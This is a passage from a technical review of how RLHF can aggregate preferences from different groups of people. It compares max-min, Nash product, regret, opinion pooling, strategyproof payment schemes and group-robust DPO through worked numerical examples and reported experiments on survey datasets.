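If the formula gives more than 1, the policy always gives A, and if it gives less than 0, the policy always gives B.

| Zero points | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | How often max-min gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less-liked response at zero | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Each group's rewards centred on their mean | −1 | −2 | 1/2 |
| Each group's favourite at zero | −2 | −4 | 1/3 |
| Less-liked response at zero, then 10 added to the smaller group's rewards | 0 | 10 | Always |

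As $c_2-c_1$ goes from −4 to 2, $q$ goes from 0 to 1. Every policy for this prompt is therefore the max-min policy for some choice of zero points, and the comparisons fit all of these choices equally well. The pooled reward selects A and the share-weighted average selects B whatever the zero points are. In the share-weighted average, the constants cancel when A is compared with B, so A stays 0.4 below B.

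Each group's reward has an undetermined constant for every prompt. MaxMin-RLHF averages a group's reward over prompts before taking the minimum over groups, so it needs only one number per group, the average of that group's constants. A developer who takes the minimum on each prompt needs every group's constant for every prompt.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a range of assumptions about comparing people's rewards. The weakest treats rewards only as rankings that can't be compared between people, and the strongest puts all rewards on one absolute scale. Max-min requires comparing reward levels between groups, while an average only requires comparing differences.

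Even reward differences may not be comparable across groups. The Bradley-Terry model measures rewards relative to the noise in people's choices, so a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger fitted differences. Suppose the smaller group's fitted rewards favour B by 4 only because its members' choices had half the noise, and each group really prefers its option by 2. A's average lead is then $0.6\times2-0.4\times2=0.4$, so the average should have selected A.

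### Zero at the worst response or at the reference model

Setting each group's zero at its least-liked response removes the arbitrary constants, but the policy then depends on which responses are available, including ones it never gives. For example, suppose the policy could also give an insulting reply, which the larger group puts 4 units below B and the smaller group puts 1 unit below A. With each group's zero at the insult, the larger group values A at 6 and B at 4, and the smaller group values A at 1 and B at 5. Max-min now gives A with probability 1/6 instead of 2/3, even though it never gives the insult. For a language model, the available responses are all the texts it could write, and annotators have probably never seen the worst of them.

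Setting the zero at the reference model's average reward avoids this, because developers can sample from that model. Each group's score is then its gain over the reference model. The max-min policy cannot leave any group worse off, since keeping the reference model would give every group a score of zero.

This guarantee can block all change. If the reference model gives A with probability $q_0$, the larger group gains $2(q-q_0)$ and the smaller group gains $-4(q-q_0)$. One of these is negative unless $q=q_0$, so max-min keeps the reference model's split. A model that gave A 95 percent of the time before tuning would still do so afterwards. The method therefore treats the pretrained model's split as a fair starting point for bargaining, which it may not be.

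Both groups can gain when they care about different prompts. In the religion and diet example, taking the minimum over the whole set of prompts, rather than on each prompt separately, would still let each group get its preferred answer on the prompt it cares about more, because both groups end up better off than under an evenly split reference model.

### Rescaling, the Nash product and regret

Neither choice of zero makes the groups' units comparable. A developer can deal with both problems by rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 for its worst response to 1 for its best. In the 60/40 case, the groups' expected rewards are then $q$ and $1-q$, and max-min selects A half the time.

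The Nash product reaches the same split without an explicit rescaling. It multiplies the groups' gains over their zero points, here $2q\times4(1-q)$, which is largest at $q=1/2$. Doubling one group's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The paper on karma economies argues that the Nash product therefore does not trade fairness off against efficiency, since a trade-off would require comparable rewards. The product still needs a meaningful zero for each group. With the insulting reply in the set, it becomes $(4+2q)(5-4q)$, which is largest at $q=0$, so A disappears.

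Insensitivity to scale also has drawbacks. If the larger group preferred A by only 0.01, rescaled max-min and the Nash product would still choose A half the time, even though the other group had 400 times as much at stake. Weak preferences are also hard to measure. If a group's true lead is 0.1 and the estimate has a typical error of 0.2, the fitted preference has the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time. Both methods then give the mistaken preference as much weight as another group's strongest preference.

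Min-max regret keeps the same reward units but sets each group's zero at its favourite response. A group's regret is how much reward it loses compared with always getting that response, and the rule minimizes the largest regret. With a KL penalty included, regret is the alignment gap from the analysis of MaxMin-RLHF. In the 60/40 case, the regrets are $2(1-q)$ and $4q$, which are equal at $q=1/3$. The smaller group gets its favourite more often because it cares more, the reverse of what happens when the zero is at the less-liked response.

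Adding a terrible response to the set doesn't change regret, but adding one that becomes a group's new favourite can. Suppose a third response is worth 5 to the larger group and −20 to the smaller, on the scale where each group values whichever of A and B it likes less at 0. The larger group's regret becomes $5-2q$, and the best policy gives A five times in six. It never gives the new response, because the smaller group would lose too much. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies need not hold for another. Its method therefore estimates each stakeholder's utilities, which remain usable when the available policies change.

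The table assumes no KL penalty and a reference model that gives A and B equally often.

| Rule | How often it gives A | Unaffected by a separate shift for each group? | Unaffected by a separate rescaling for each group? | Other responses that can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-weighted average | Never | Yes | No | None |
| Max-min on raw rewards | Anything from never to always | No | No | None |
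| Max-min, zero at worst response | 2/3 | Yes | No | Each group's worst |
| Max-min, zero at reference model | 1/2 | Yes | No | Those the reference model gives |
| Max-min, each group rescaled to 0–1 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Each group's best and worst |
| Nash product, zero at worst response | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Each group's worst |
| Min-max regret | 1/3 | Yes | No | Each group's best |

All seven are unaffected if every group's rewards shift by the same amount or stretch by the same factor.

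### Which rules need no zero point

Apart from the average, every rule in the table that gives the same answer when each group's rewards are shifted separately depends on responses other than the one being scored. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They show that a function $f$ that turns the groups' rewards for one response into a single score must be affine (a weighted sum of the group rewards plus a constant) to give the same answer for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons.

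The proof is short. Let $\mathbf r$ be the list of group rewards for a response and $\mathbf c$ a list of arbitrary shifts, one per group. With a KL penalty, the policy depends on the differences in score between responses, so shifts must leave those differences alone:

$$f(\mathbf r+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf c)=f(\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf 0).$$

Write $\psi(\mathbf r)=f(\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf 0)$, and this becomes $\psi(\mathbf r+\mathbf c)=\psi(\mathbf r)+\psi(\mathbf c)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. (Shirali and colleagues' formal statement requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same. That is slightly too little, because the exponential of an average always ranks responses as the average does but isn't affine.)

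Shirali and colleagues list max-min and Nash welfare among the rules that their result excludes, which is correct for raw rewards. MaxMin-RLHF takes its minimum over a whole policy rather than a single response, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the 60/40 case shows that MaxMin-RLHF fails the same test.

The exclusion doesn't extend to versions that set zero at the worst response, the favourite or the reference model, because their scores also depend on rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues make the same exception for the Borda count in a footnote and attribute its erratic behaviour to this dependence. They estimated group rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136.

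A developer who has only comparisons must therefore accept either a weighted average or some dependence on other responses. Another kind of data could remove this dilemma. For instance, if annotators also judged whether each reply was acceptable, each group's zero could be set at the point where replies become acceptable. Groups might still have different standards for "acceptable", but the zero would at least be based on annotators' judgments.

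The theorem does not specify the weights. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weight per user, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. *The Sign Estimator* instead supports adding up users' utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about rational choice under risk. But fixed weights cannot do everything that max-min does. In the 60/40 case, the weighted average selects A if the larger group has more than two thirds of the weight and B if it has less. Without a KL penalty, it selects a mixture only when A and B tie exactly, and then any mixture is equally good.

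### Learning the average

Anonymous comparisons do not reveal the average reward, so a developer who chooses it still needs to know something about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues found a simple method for the case where one member of every group judges each pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ are

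$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

where $\Delta_u$ is group $u$'s lead for $y_1$. The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of groups, is exactly the average lead.

In the 60/40 case, with one judge from each group, both choose A 1.6 percent of the time and both choose B 11.7 percent of the time. When the judges agree, the odds of A over B are therefore about $e^{-2}$, and half the log of these odds is −1, the correct equal-weight average. But the method discards the other 87 percent of pairs, on which the judges disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that recovers the best policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. They suggest fitting a reward to each group and averaging the results, which uses all the data but requires more models.

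A test of the unanimity method used Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The trained reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary pooling. For policies trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. The simulation kept drawing judgements on each pair until the groups agreed, so these gains don't account for the discarded labels.

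### From the average to the minimum

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, place the average, the Nash product and the minimum in one family. For positive rewards $u_1,\dots,u_M$, the family is

$$W_\alpha=\begin{cases}\sum_m u_m^\alpha & 0<\alpha\le1,\\ \prod_m u_m & \alpha=0,\\ -\sum_m u_m^\alpha & \alpha<0.\end{cases}$$

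At $\alpha=1$ this rule ranks responses by their average reward. Lower values give more weight to those with lower rewards, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity the rule becomes leximin, which compares the lowest rewards first, breaks a tie by comparing the second lowest, and so on. Only this family of rules satisfies a particular set of six axioms. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from the better-off to the worse-off, and another requires that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same factor leave the choice unchanged.

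None of the listed axioms requires the ranking of replies to stay the same when a constant is added to one group's rewards. In the earlier example, the secular reply was worth 8 to the larger group and 2 to the smaller, and the mixed reply 6 and 5. The mixed reply therefore has the higher product, 30 to 16. If 10 is added to the smaller group's rewards, the secular reply has the higher product, 96 to 90. Zhong and colleagues therefore subtract each group's lowest reward on the prompt before multiplying, and mention subtracting the reward under a reference policy as an alternative.

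Their algorithm also allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It finds the range of rewards that the data make plausible for each group, scores a policy by the lowest Nash value within those ranges, and picks the policy with the highest such score. With high probability, the policy's Nash value falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$M\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}+\frac{d\,r^2\log d+r\log(M/\delta)}{Mn}}.$$

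Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n$ the number of comparisons from each group, $d$ the number of features that describe a response, and $r$ the number of underlying traits that all groups share. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, and $C^*$ is larger when the data cover the relevant responses poorly.

With very many groups, the second fraction becomes negligible, and the number of comparisons each group needs depends on $r^2$ rather than $d$. This saving requires $r^2$ to be much smaller than the number of groups, so a developer whose groups are five countries should expect little from it. Because of the factor $M$ outside the square root, doubling the number of groups can also require four times as many comparisons from each group to reach the same target.

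The product of the groups' rewards shrinks as groups are added, which makes a guarantee of coming close to the best product weaker than it looks. If 20 groups each have a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is about 0.0008, so almost any policy would come within 0.01 of the best product.

Because each group's zero is set at its worst response, the term $C^*$ depends on the responses that each group likes least as well as those that the best policy gives. Developers would have to collect comparisons involving bad responses just to find out where the zeros are.

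The algorithm chooses one fixed response per prompt. In the 60/40 case, A and B both have a Nash product of zero because each is one group's worst response, so the rule ranks them equally. The even split requires a randomised policy. Zhong and colleagues also multiply rewards on each prompt before averaging over prompts, so in this version groups cannot trade a loss on one prompt for a gain on another.

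### Combining opinions instead of rewards

*Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines people's rewards with a formula, $\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha$, that ranges from the average to the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues note that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards leaves the formula's choice unchanged, while multiplying them all by a common factor may not. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice as doubling $\alpha$. Adding different constants to different people's rewards can also change the choice, unless $\alpha$ is zero. Their algorithm subtracts the reference policy's score only after combining the rewards, so it doesn't remove each person's own constant.

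Their error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person. A matching lower bound shows that, for some sets of features, no method can beat this rate at any value of $\alpha$. Recruiting more annotators makes their shared features easier to learn, but it cannot replace comparisons from each annotator.

Park and colleagues also propose collecting a different kind of feedback. Each labeller assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the developer combines these opinions directly:

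$$P(a)\ \propto\ \Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the formula gives the ordinary average of the opinions, and at $\alpha=0$ it gives their geometric mean. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the result for each answer approaches the lowest probability that anyone gives it, rescaled so that the results add up to one.

Opinions have no free constant, because each labeller's probabilities must add up to one. If each group in the 60/40 case submits its Bradley-Terry probabilities as one opinion, the larger group gives A 88 percent and B 12 percent, and the smaller gives A 2 percent and B 98 percent. Taking the lower probability for each response and rescaling gives A about 13 percent. A group's log probability for a response is its reward minus a constant, and when preferences are strong, that constant is close to the reward for the group's favourite response.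 Combining opinions this way therefore sets each group's zero near the reward for its favourite, as min-max regret does.

Park and colleagues state that combining opinions is equivalent to combining rewards with $\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha$ if choices follow the Plackett–Luce model (Bradley-Terry extended to more than two options) and everyone's rewards have a common lower bound. The 60/40 case is a counterexample. If each group's less-liked response has reward 0, both groups share the lower bound 0, but the lower of the two groups' rewards is 0 for both A and B, which implies an even split rather than 13 percent. The equivalence holds for every $\alpha$ if the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over the responses is the same for each labeller. At $\alpha=0$ this condition isn't needed, because the sums cancel.

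### Paying for honest reports

Taking the lowest opinion of each answer gives individual labellers a great deal of power. In an example from Park and colleagues, one labeller gives the first answer 60 percent and everybody else gives it 20 percent. If all report honestly, the lowest figures are 20 percent for the first answer and 40 percent for the second, so after rescaling to sum to one, the first answer gets a third of the probability. If the lone labeller claims 13/15 (about 87 percent) for the first answer, the lowest figure for the second falls to 2/15, and the first answer gets exactly the 60 percent that labeller prefers. This works however many other labellers there are, whereas under an ordinary average, one labeller among a million would have almost no effect.

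*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF has a similar weakness. In its example, response $a$ is worth 1/2 to both labellers, while $b$ is worth 3/4 to one and 3/8 to the other. Max-min chooses $a$, but if the labeller who prefers $b$ pretends that $a$ is worth less than 3/8, it chooses $b$.

To remove the incentive to lie, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the combined opinion with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each labeller pays an amount equal to the extra distance that their report imposes on everyone else. A labeller's total loss is therefore the distance from their true opinion to the result, plus the distance from everyone else's reports to it, minus an amount the labeller cannot affect. If the labeller reports honestly, the developer's choice minimises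 this loss, so lying cannot help. With suitable distance measures, the mechanism reproduces the opinion formula above.

The mechanism requires people to pay for giving feedback. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company by adjusting what it pays its labellers. The mechanism also assumes that a given distance between the combined result and a person's own opinion is worth the same amount of money to everyone. The payments therefore still depend on comparing preferences between people, and a rich labeller could buy more influence.

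### Average, minimum and adaptive weights in practice

The most direct tests of these rules come from federated training, in which each group keeps its data private and sends only rewards to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used the model Gemma-2-2B and 2,554 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, with each country as a group. The model either predicted the distribution of answers or ranked them. A small network trained on survey data estimated each country's answers, and the reward measured how closely the model's output matched those estimates.

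These rewards avoid the zero-point problem because they don't come from comparisons. On the ranking measures, every country scores 1 when the model matches it perfectly, so a country's regret is 1 minus its score. Training on the lowest score therefore applies min-max regret to each question separately.

The ranking results below use a score that gives credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit near the top. (Srewa and colleagues call it a Borda score, but it isn't the Borda count.)

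| Reward used in training | Average over countries | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest country's | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest country's | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Training on the lowest-scoring country's reward produced the worst result for the lowest-scoring country, slightly below training on the highest-scoring country's reward. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the lowest score under adaptive weighting, but its table lists 0.61 as the average. The differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be noise, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may be unusually easy to align across groups.

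When the model predicted distributions, the adaptive method had little chance to differ from a plain average. It switches to one whenever an index of equality between groups reaches 0.9, and the model already scored at least 0.97 on two of the three distribution measures before reinforcement learning began.

In April 2026, Srewa and colleagues raised that threshold to 0.99 in APPA and added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also added OpinionQA, a set of American surveys with demographic groups in place of countries. Each cell gives the average score over groups, then the lowest group's score.

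| Data and task | Model | Lowest reward | Average reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, distribution | Gemma | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US groups, distribution | Gemma | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
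| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA has the best score for the lowest-scoring group in nine of the eleven rows. On the remaining task, predicting the answers of American groups, training Qwen on the lowest reward gave a higher average than APPA, 0.823 to 0.780.

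Training on the lowest reward helped the lowest group more than plain averaging did in all six ranking rows, but it did slightly worse in three of the five distribution rows. One likely reason is that training combined the groups' rewards on each question, while the reported score averages each group's results over all questions before taking the minimum. These are different targets, as the religion and diet example showed.

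The headline gain of 28 percent for the worst-off group comes from Gemma's ranking of answers by country, where the lowest score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with plain averaging. Gemma scored 0.434 before any of this training, so much of the gain comes from avoiding the drop that occurred with plain averaging. On the American rankings, none of the three methods raised the lowest group's score for Gemma or Qwen above its level after supervised fine-tuning alone.

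The tables don't show how much scores vary over repeated runs, but the two papers share one experiment. Both trained Gemma-2-2B with plain averaging to rank answers by country, though with different training settings. The lowest country scored 0.47 in the first paper and 0.359 in the second, a larger difference than almost any between the rules. APPA's advantage on the distribution task looks more reliable, since it appears for the lowest group in all five rows.

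APPA would also need a zero point if its rewards came from comparisons, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards would lower that group's weight.

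## Minimising the worst group's training loss, and answering groups differently

Max-min training compares the levels of different groups' rewards, so it needs a zero point for each group. A training loss does not, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose a group-wise objective built on this loss. Their method, group-robust preference optimization, minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization.)

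The method changes DPO in two ways. It adds the user's group to the prompt, so the model sees $x_g$ (prompt $x$ with a label for group $g$) instead of $x$ alone. It also replaces the average loss with the largest group loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L_g(\pi),\qquad L_g(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x_g,y_w)-s_\pi(x_g,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The average runs over group $g$'s own comparisons, and $s_\pi$ is the same quantity as in ordinary DPO.

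### A game between the policy and the weights

The largest of several losses is also the largest weighted average of them, since the best way to raise the average is to put all the weight on the worst group. The objective is therefore equivalent to a game,

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights $\alpha$ to raise it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. MaxMin-RLHF gives each training step entirely to the group that is currently worst off, but here the weights move gradually:

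1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset of $N$ comparisons. Let $g$ be its group, with $N_g$ comparisons, and let $\ell$ be the current loss on it.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Change the policy to lower the loss on that comparison, with a step proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being sampled less often. Suppose one group supplies 80 percent of the comparisons and has a typical loss of 0.4, while the other supplies 20 percent and has a typical loss of 0.9. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Five steps draw, on average, four comparisons from the larger group and one from the smaller. These updates multiply the larger group's weight by 1.22 in total and the smaller group's by 1.57. After rescaling, the smaller group has 56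 percent of the weight, and its share keeps growing as long as its loss is higher.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the expected worst-group loss is above the lowest achievable one by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_g N_g}\Big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K B_\ell^2\log K\Big)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, and the three constants $B$ bound the size of the policy's parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. If the smallest group supplies 1 percent of the comparisons, the same guarantee takes 20 times as many steps as it would at 20 percent. Choosing a group uniformly and then one of its comparisons would replace $N/\min_g N_g$ with $K$, which is never larger. Ramesh and colleagues still prefer the version above because it is numerically more stable.

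The proof requires a convex loss, which DPO has if fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer. It also applies to the average of the policies from all $T$ steps, whereas the algorithm returns the last one. It covers only how well the algorithm fits its training comparisons, and more steps will not help if a small group's few comparisons misrepresent that group.

### What the group label changes

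Without the group label, this objective could leave the model untrained. In the example of the grieving user, 70 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller choose the secular reply. Let $q$ be the probability of that choice that a single policy implies. The groups' losses are then

$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.2\log q-0.8\log(1-q).$$

The two groups' losses are equal only at $q=0.5$, and moving $q in either direction raises one of them. But at $q=0.5$ the policy has not moved from the reference model. The same holds for any pair of replies on which the majorities of two groups disagree, however large the majorities are.

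When the prompt includes the group label, each group has its own version of the prompt, and the policy can fit both. Ramesh and colleagues prove that applying the ordinary solution for a KL-penalised reward to each group's own reward maximises the lowest of the groups' penalised rewards as well as their average. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each reply half the time, the larger group gets the secular reply 70 percent of the time and the smaller group 20 percent. The zero points of the groups' rewards don't affect this policy either, because any constant added to a group's reward cancels.

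Group-robust preference optimization resembles the max-min objective, but its groups conflict for a different reason. In MaxMin-RLHF, the groups want different things from one distribution of replies, so even perfect data would not reconcile them. In group-robust preference optimization, they compete only for a shared network's parameters and training steps. A model with enough data and capacity would therefore satisfy every group under the plain average too, without the worst-group objective.

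The model needs information about the user's group both during and after training. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts often have relevant data, such as custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations.

### A high loss can mean a divided group

No policy can predict which way the next member of a divided group will choose. If a share $p$ of a group prefers one of two replies, the group's loss cannot fall below

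$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This floor on the loss is 0.693 for a group that splits 50–50 and 0.325 for one that splits 90–10. Training cannot distinguish a group with a high floor from one that the model serves badly, so it keeps moving weight to the evenly divided group, whose loss cannot fall any further.

If those are the only two groups, the worst-group loss cannot go below 0.693, whatever the model does for the 90–10 group. The reference model corresponds to $q=0.5$, so its loss is exactly 0.693 for every group, and it minimises the worst-group loss before any training. The policy that fits both groups has the same worst-group loss. In practice the model will have learned something from the 90–10 group before that group's weight becomes negligible, but how much depends on the step sizes and not on the objective. Brodkey and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. Controlling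 the largest loss does not control how far each group's loss is above its own minimum, and that gap can be large even for a group whose loss is below the largest.

The floor also falls as preferences get stronger, because people with strong preferences choose more predictably. In the 60/40 case, where the groups' leads are 2 and 4 units, a model given each person's group can't get its loss below 0.37 for the larger group and 0.09 for the smaller. The weights will therefore tend to favour the larger group, which has less at stake.

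Ramesh and colleagues offer a modified objective that softens this. It adds the largest loss, multiplied by $\chi$, to a weighted average of all the losses, multiplied by $1-\chi$. They introduced it because the worst-case objective may be too conservative and harm average performance, but it also removes the tie whenever $\chi$ is below 1. Every group in the average then keeps some weight permanently, so the policy that fits both groups is strictly better than the reference model. They leave the choice of $\chi$ open.

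A more direct remedy is to minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is its loss minus its floor. For a single policy and the same two groups, minimising the worst-group loss keeps $q$ at 0.5. Minimising the largest regret gives $q\approx0.72$, where each group's loss is 0.10 above its floor. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example where a model estimates the average of two sources of data, one noiseless and one very noisy. Minimising the worst loss gives a largest regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 when minimising the largest regret. The paper also describes a case where minimising the worst loss is arguably the right choice.

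Using regret takes more work, since a developer needs extra training runs to find each group's loss floor. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) proposes a method that avoids these runs and is nearly twice as fast as computing regret directly. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the method had lower group regret than worst-group training when the groups had different amounts of noise, but did slightly worse when they didn't. None of these experiments involved human preferences between texts.

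### The version with squared loss

DPO has trouble when a dataset contains only one judgement of each pair of responses. A single choice looks like certainty, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, and the policy can end up ignoring the KL penalty. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}.$$

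Ramesh and colleagues use this loss in the same game. If only the last layer changes and the reference model is uniform, each policy update becomes a weighted linear regression with an exact solution.

The floors remain under a squared loss. When a group splits $p$ to $1-p$, its average loss is lowest at $h=(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where it equals $4p(1-p)$ times the reference model's loss. An evenly divided group therefore cannot get below its initial loss, while a 90–10 group can get down to 36 percent of it.

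### Two simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested both versions on simulated data, with eight numbered actions in place of responses and 300 comparisons labelled without noise. They compared the robust methods with plain DPO and IPO and with reweighted versions, which divide each comparison's loss by the size of its group. For each method they measured the worst group's loss and reward error. Reward error is the true reward a group loses when it gets the policy's top-ranked action instead of its own favourite.

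The robust methods were slightly better than reweighting when the groups differed only in size, 80 to 20, and much better when one group's comparisons were also harder to learn. Reweighting corrects only for the amount of data, so it is identical to plain training when the groups are the same size.

In the main version of this test, however, the two groups have the same preferences. Each action has four features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The second group's features are the first group's with neighbouring entries swapped, and its true weights are swapped in the same way, from (1, 3, 1, 3) to (3, 1, 3, 1). The swaps cancel, so both groups assign the same reward to every action. The policy performs poorly only because it must apply one set of four weights to both feature lists. The test isolates conflict over capacity, but it doesn't show what happens when people want different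 things.

Another version keeps the features the same for both groups and swaps only the weights. The groups then disagree, but a single policy has to serve both because it cannot distinguish them. When one group's comparisons were harder to learn, robust DPO had the lowest worst-case reward error of any method. Robust IPO reduced the worst group's loss but had a higher worst-case reward error than plain IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

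### Five countries

Ramesh and colleagues ran their language model experiment on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They prompted the model to give the opinion of people in a named country by answering with a letter.

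To turn percentages into comparisons, they made each country's most popular answer the winning response and a randomly chosen other answer the losing one. If 40 percent of Egyptians choose one answer, 35 percent another and 25 percent a third, the first answer wins every comparison. The data don't show how close the result was, and the views of Egyptians who chose another answer are lost before training begins. The stated goal was to match each country's distribution of answers, but these data push the model towards the top answer alone.

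This also hides the difference between loss and welfare. Every country now looks unanimous on every question, so every country's minimum possible loss is zero. With the full percentages, countries with closely divided opinions would have received more weight merely for being divided.

After one round of supervised training on the most popular answers, Ramesh and colleagues trained the model with either plain or robust IPO, using five random seeds. Robust IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy (the share of test pairs ordered correctly) for the worst country. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst countries. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups (Egypt and Japan, if the numbering follows the order above) and fell for the other three.

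Those two groups were already behind after supervised training, and Ramesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the original Gemma model. A shortage of data cannot be the reason if the fifth group is Japan, which has more questions than any other country. Reweighting by group size would then have reduced Japan's influence, whereas weights based on the loss increased it. But Ramesh and colleagues tested no reweighted baseline on the survey data. Each test set held only a tenth of the country's questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan. If a country's true accuracy is around 70 percent, the standard error on a test of that size is 5 to 8 points. The error in the difference between two methods may be smaller, since both answer the same questions.

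Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, also found little advantage. Their method combines the worst-group objective with protection against changes in prompts and labels, but one of their baselines uses the worst-group objective alone, which makes it a form of group-robust preference optimization. In ten comparisons across two small models and several kinds of test data, that baseline's worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below plain DPO to 1.3 points above. Their six groups were clusters of similar texts labelled by reward models, so the comparisons test the reweighting but not how well it handles disagreement between annotators.

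### Keeping the minority within a group

*Group Distributional Preference Optimization* is a method for the people whom the five-country data left out. It splits an answer into two steps, as *A-IPO* (2025) sets out. The model first predicts how a group's beliefs $b$ about a question are distributed, then writes a response that fits one of them:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,b).$$

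Training adds two losses together. One is a DPO loss for responses given a belief, and the other penalises the difference between the predicted and actual shares of each belief.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA. For the United States, it reduced a measure of the distance between the model's opinions and those of survey respondents from 0.385 under DPO to 0.188 with GPT-2 Large, and from 0.352 to 0.068 with the larger Pythia-2.8B. Supervised training alone also came closer than DPO, at 0.261 and 0.122, which fits DPO's tendency to exaggerate a majority when its penalty is weak. In a sample question about the European Union's climate policy, the DPO model leaned towards the view that 56 percent of respondents held, while the method produced an answer for the 8 percent who thought the EU was doing a very bad job.

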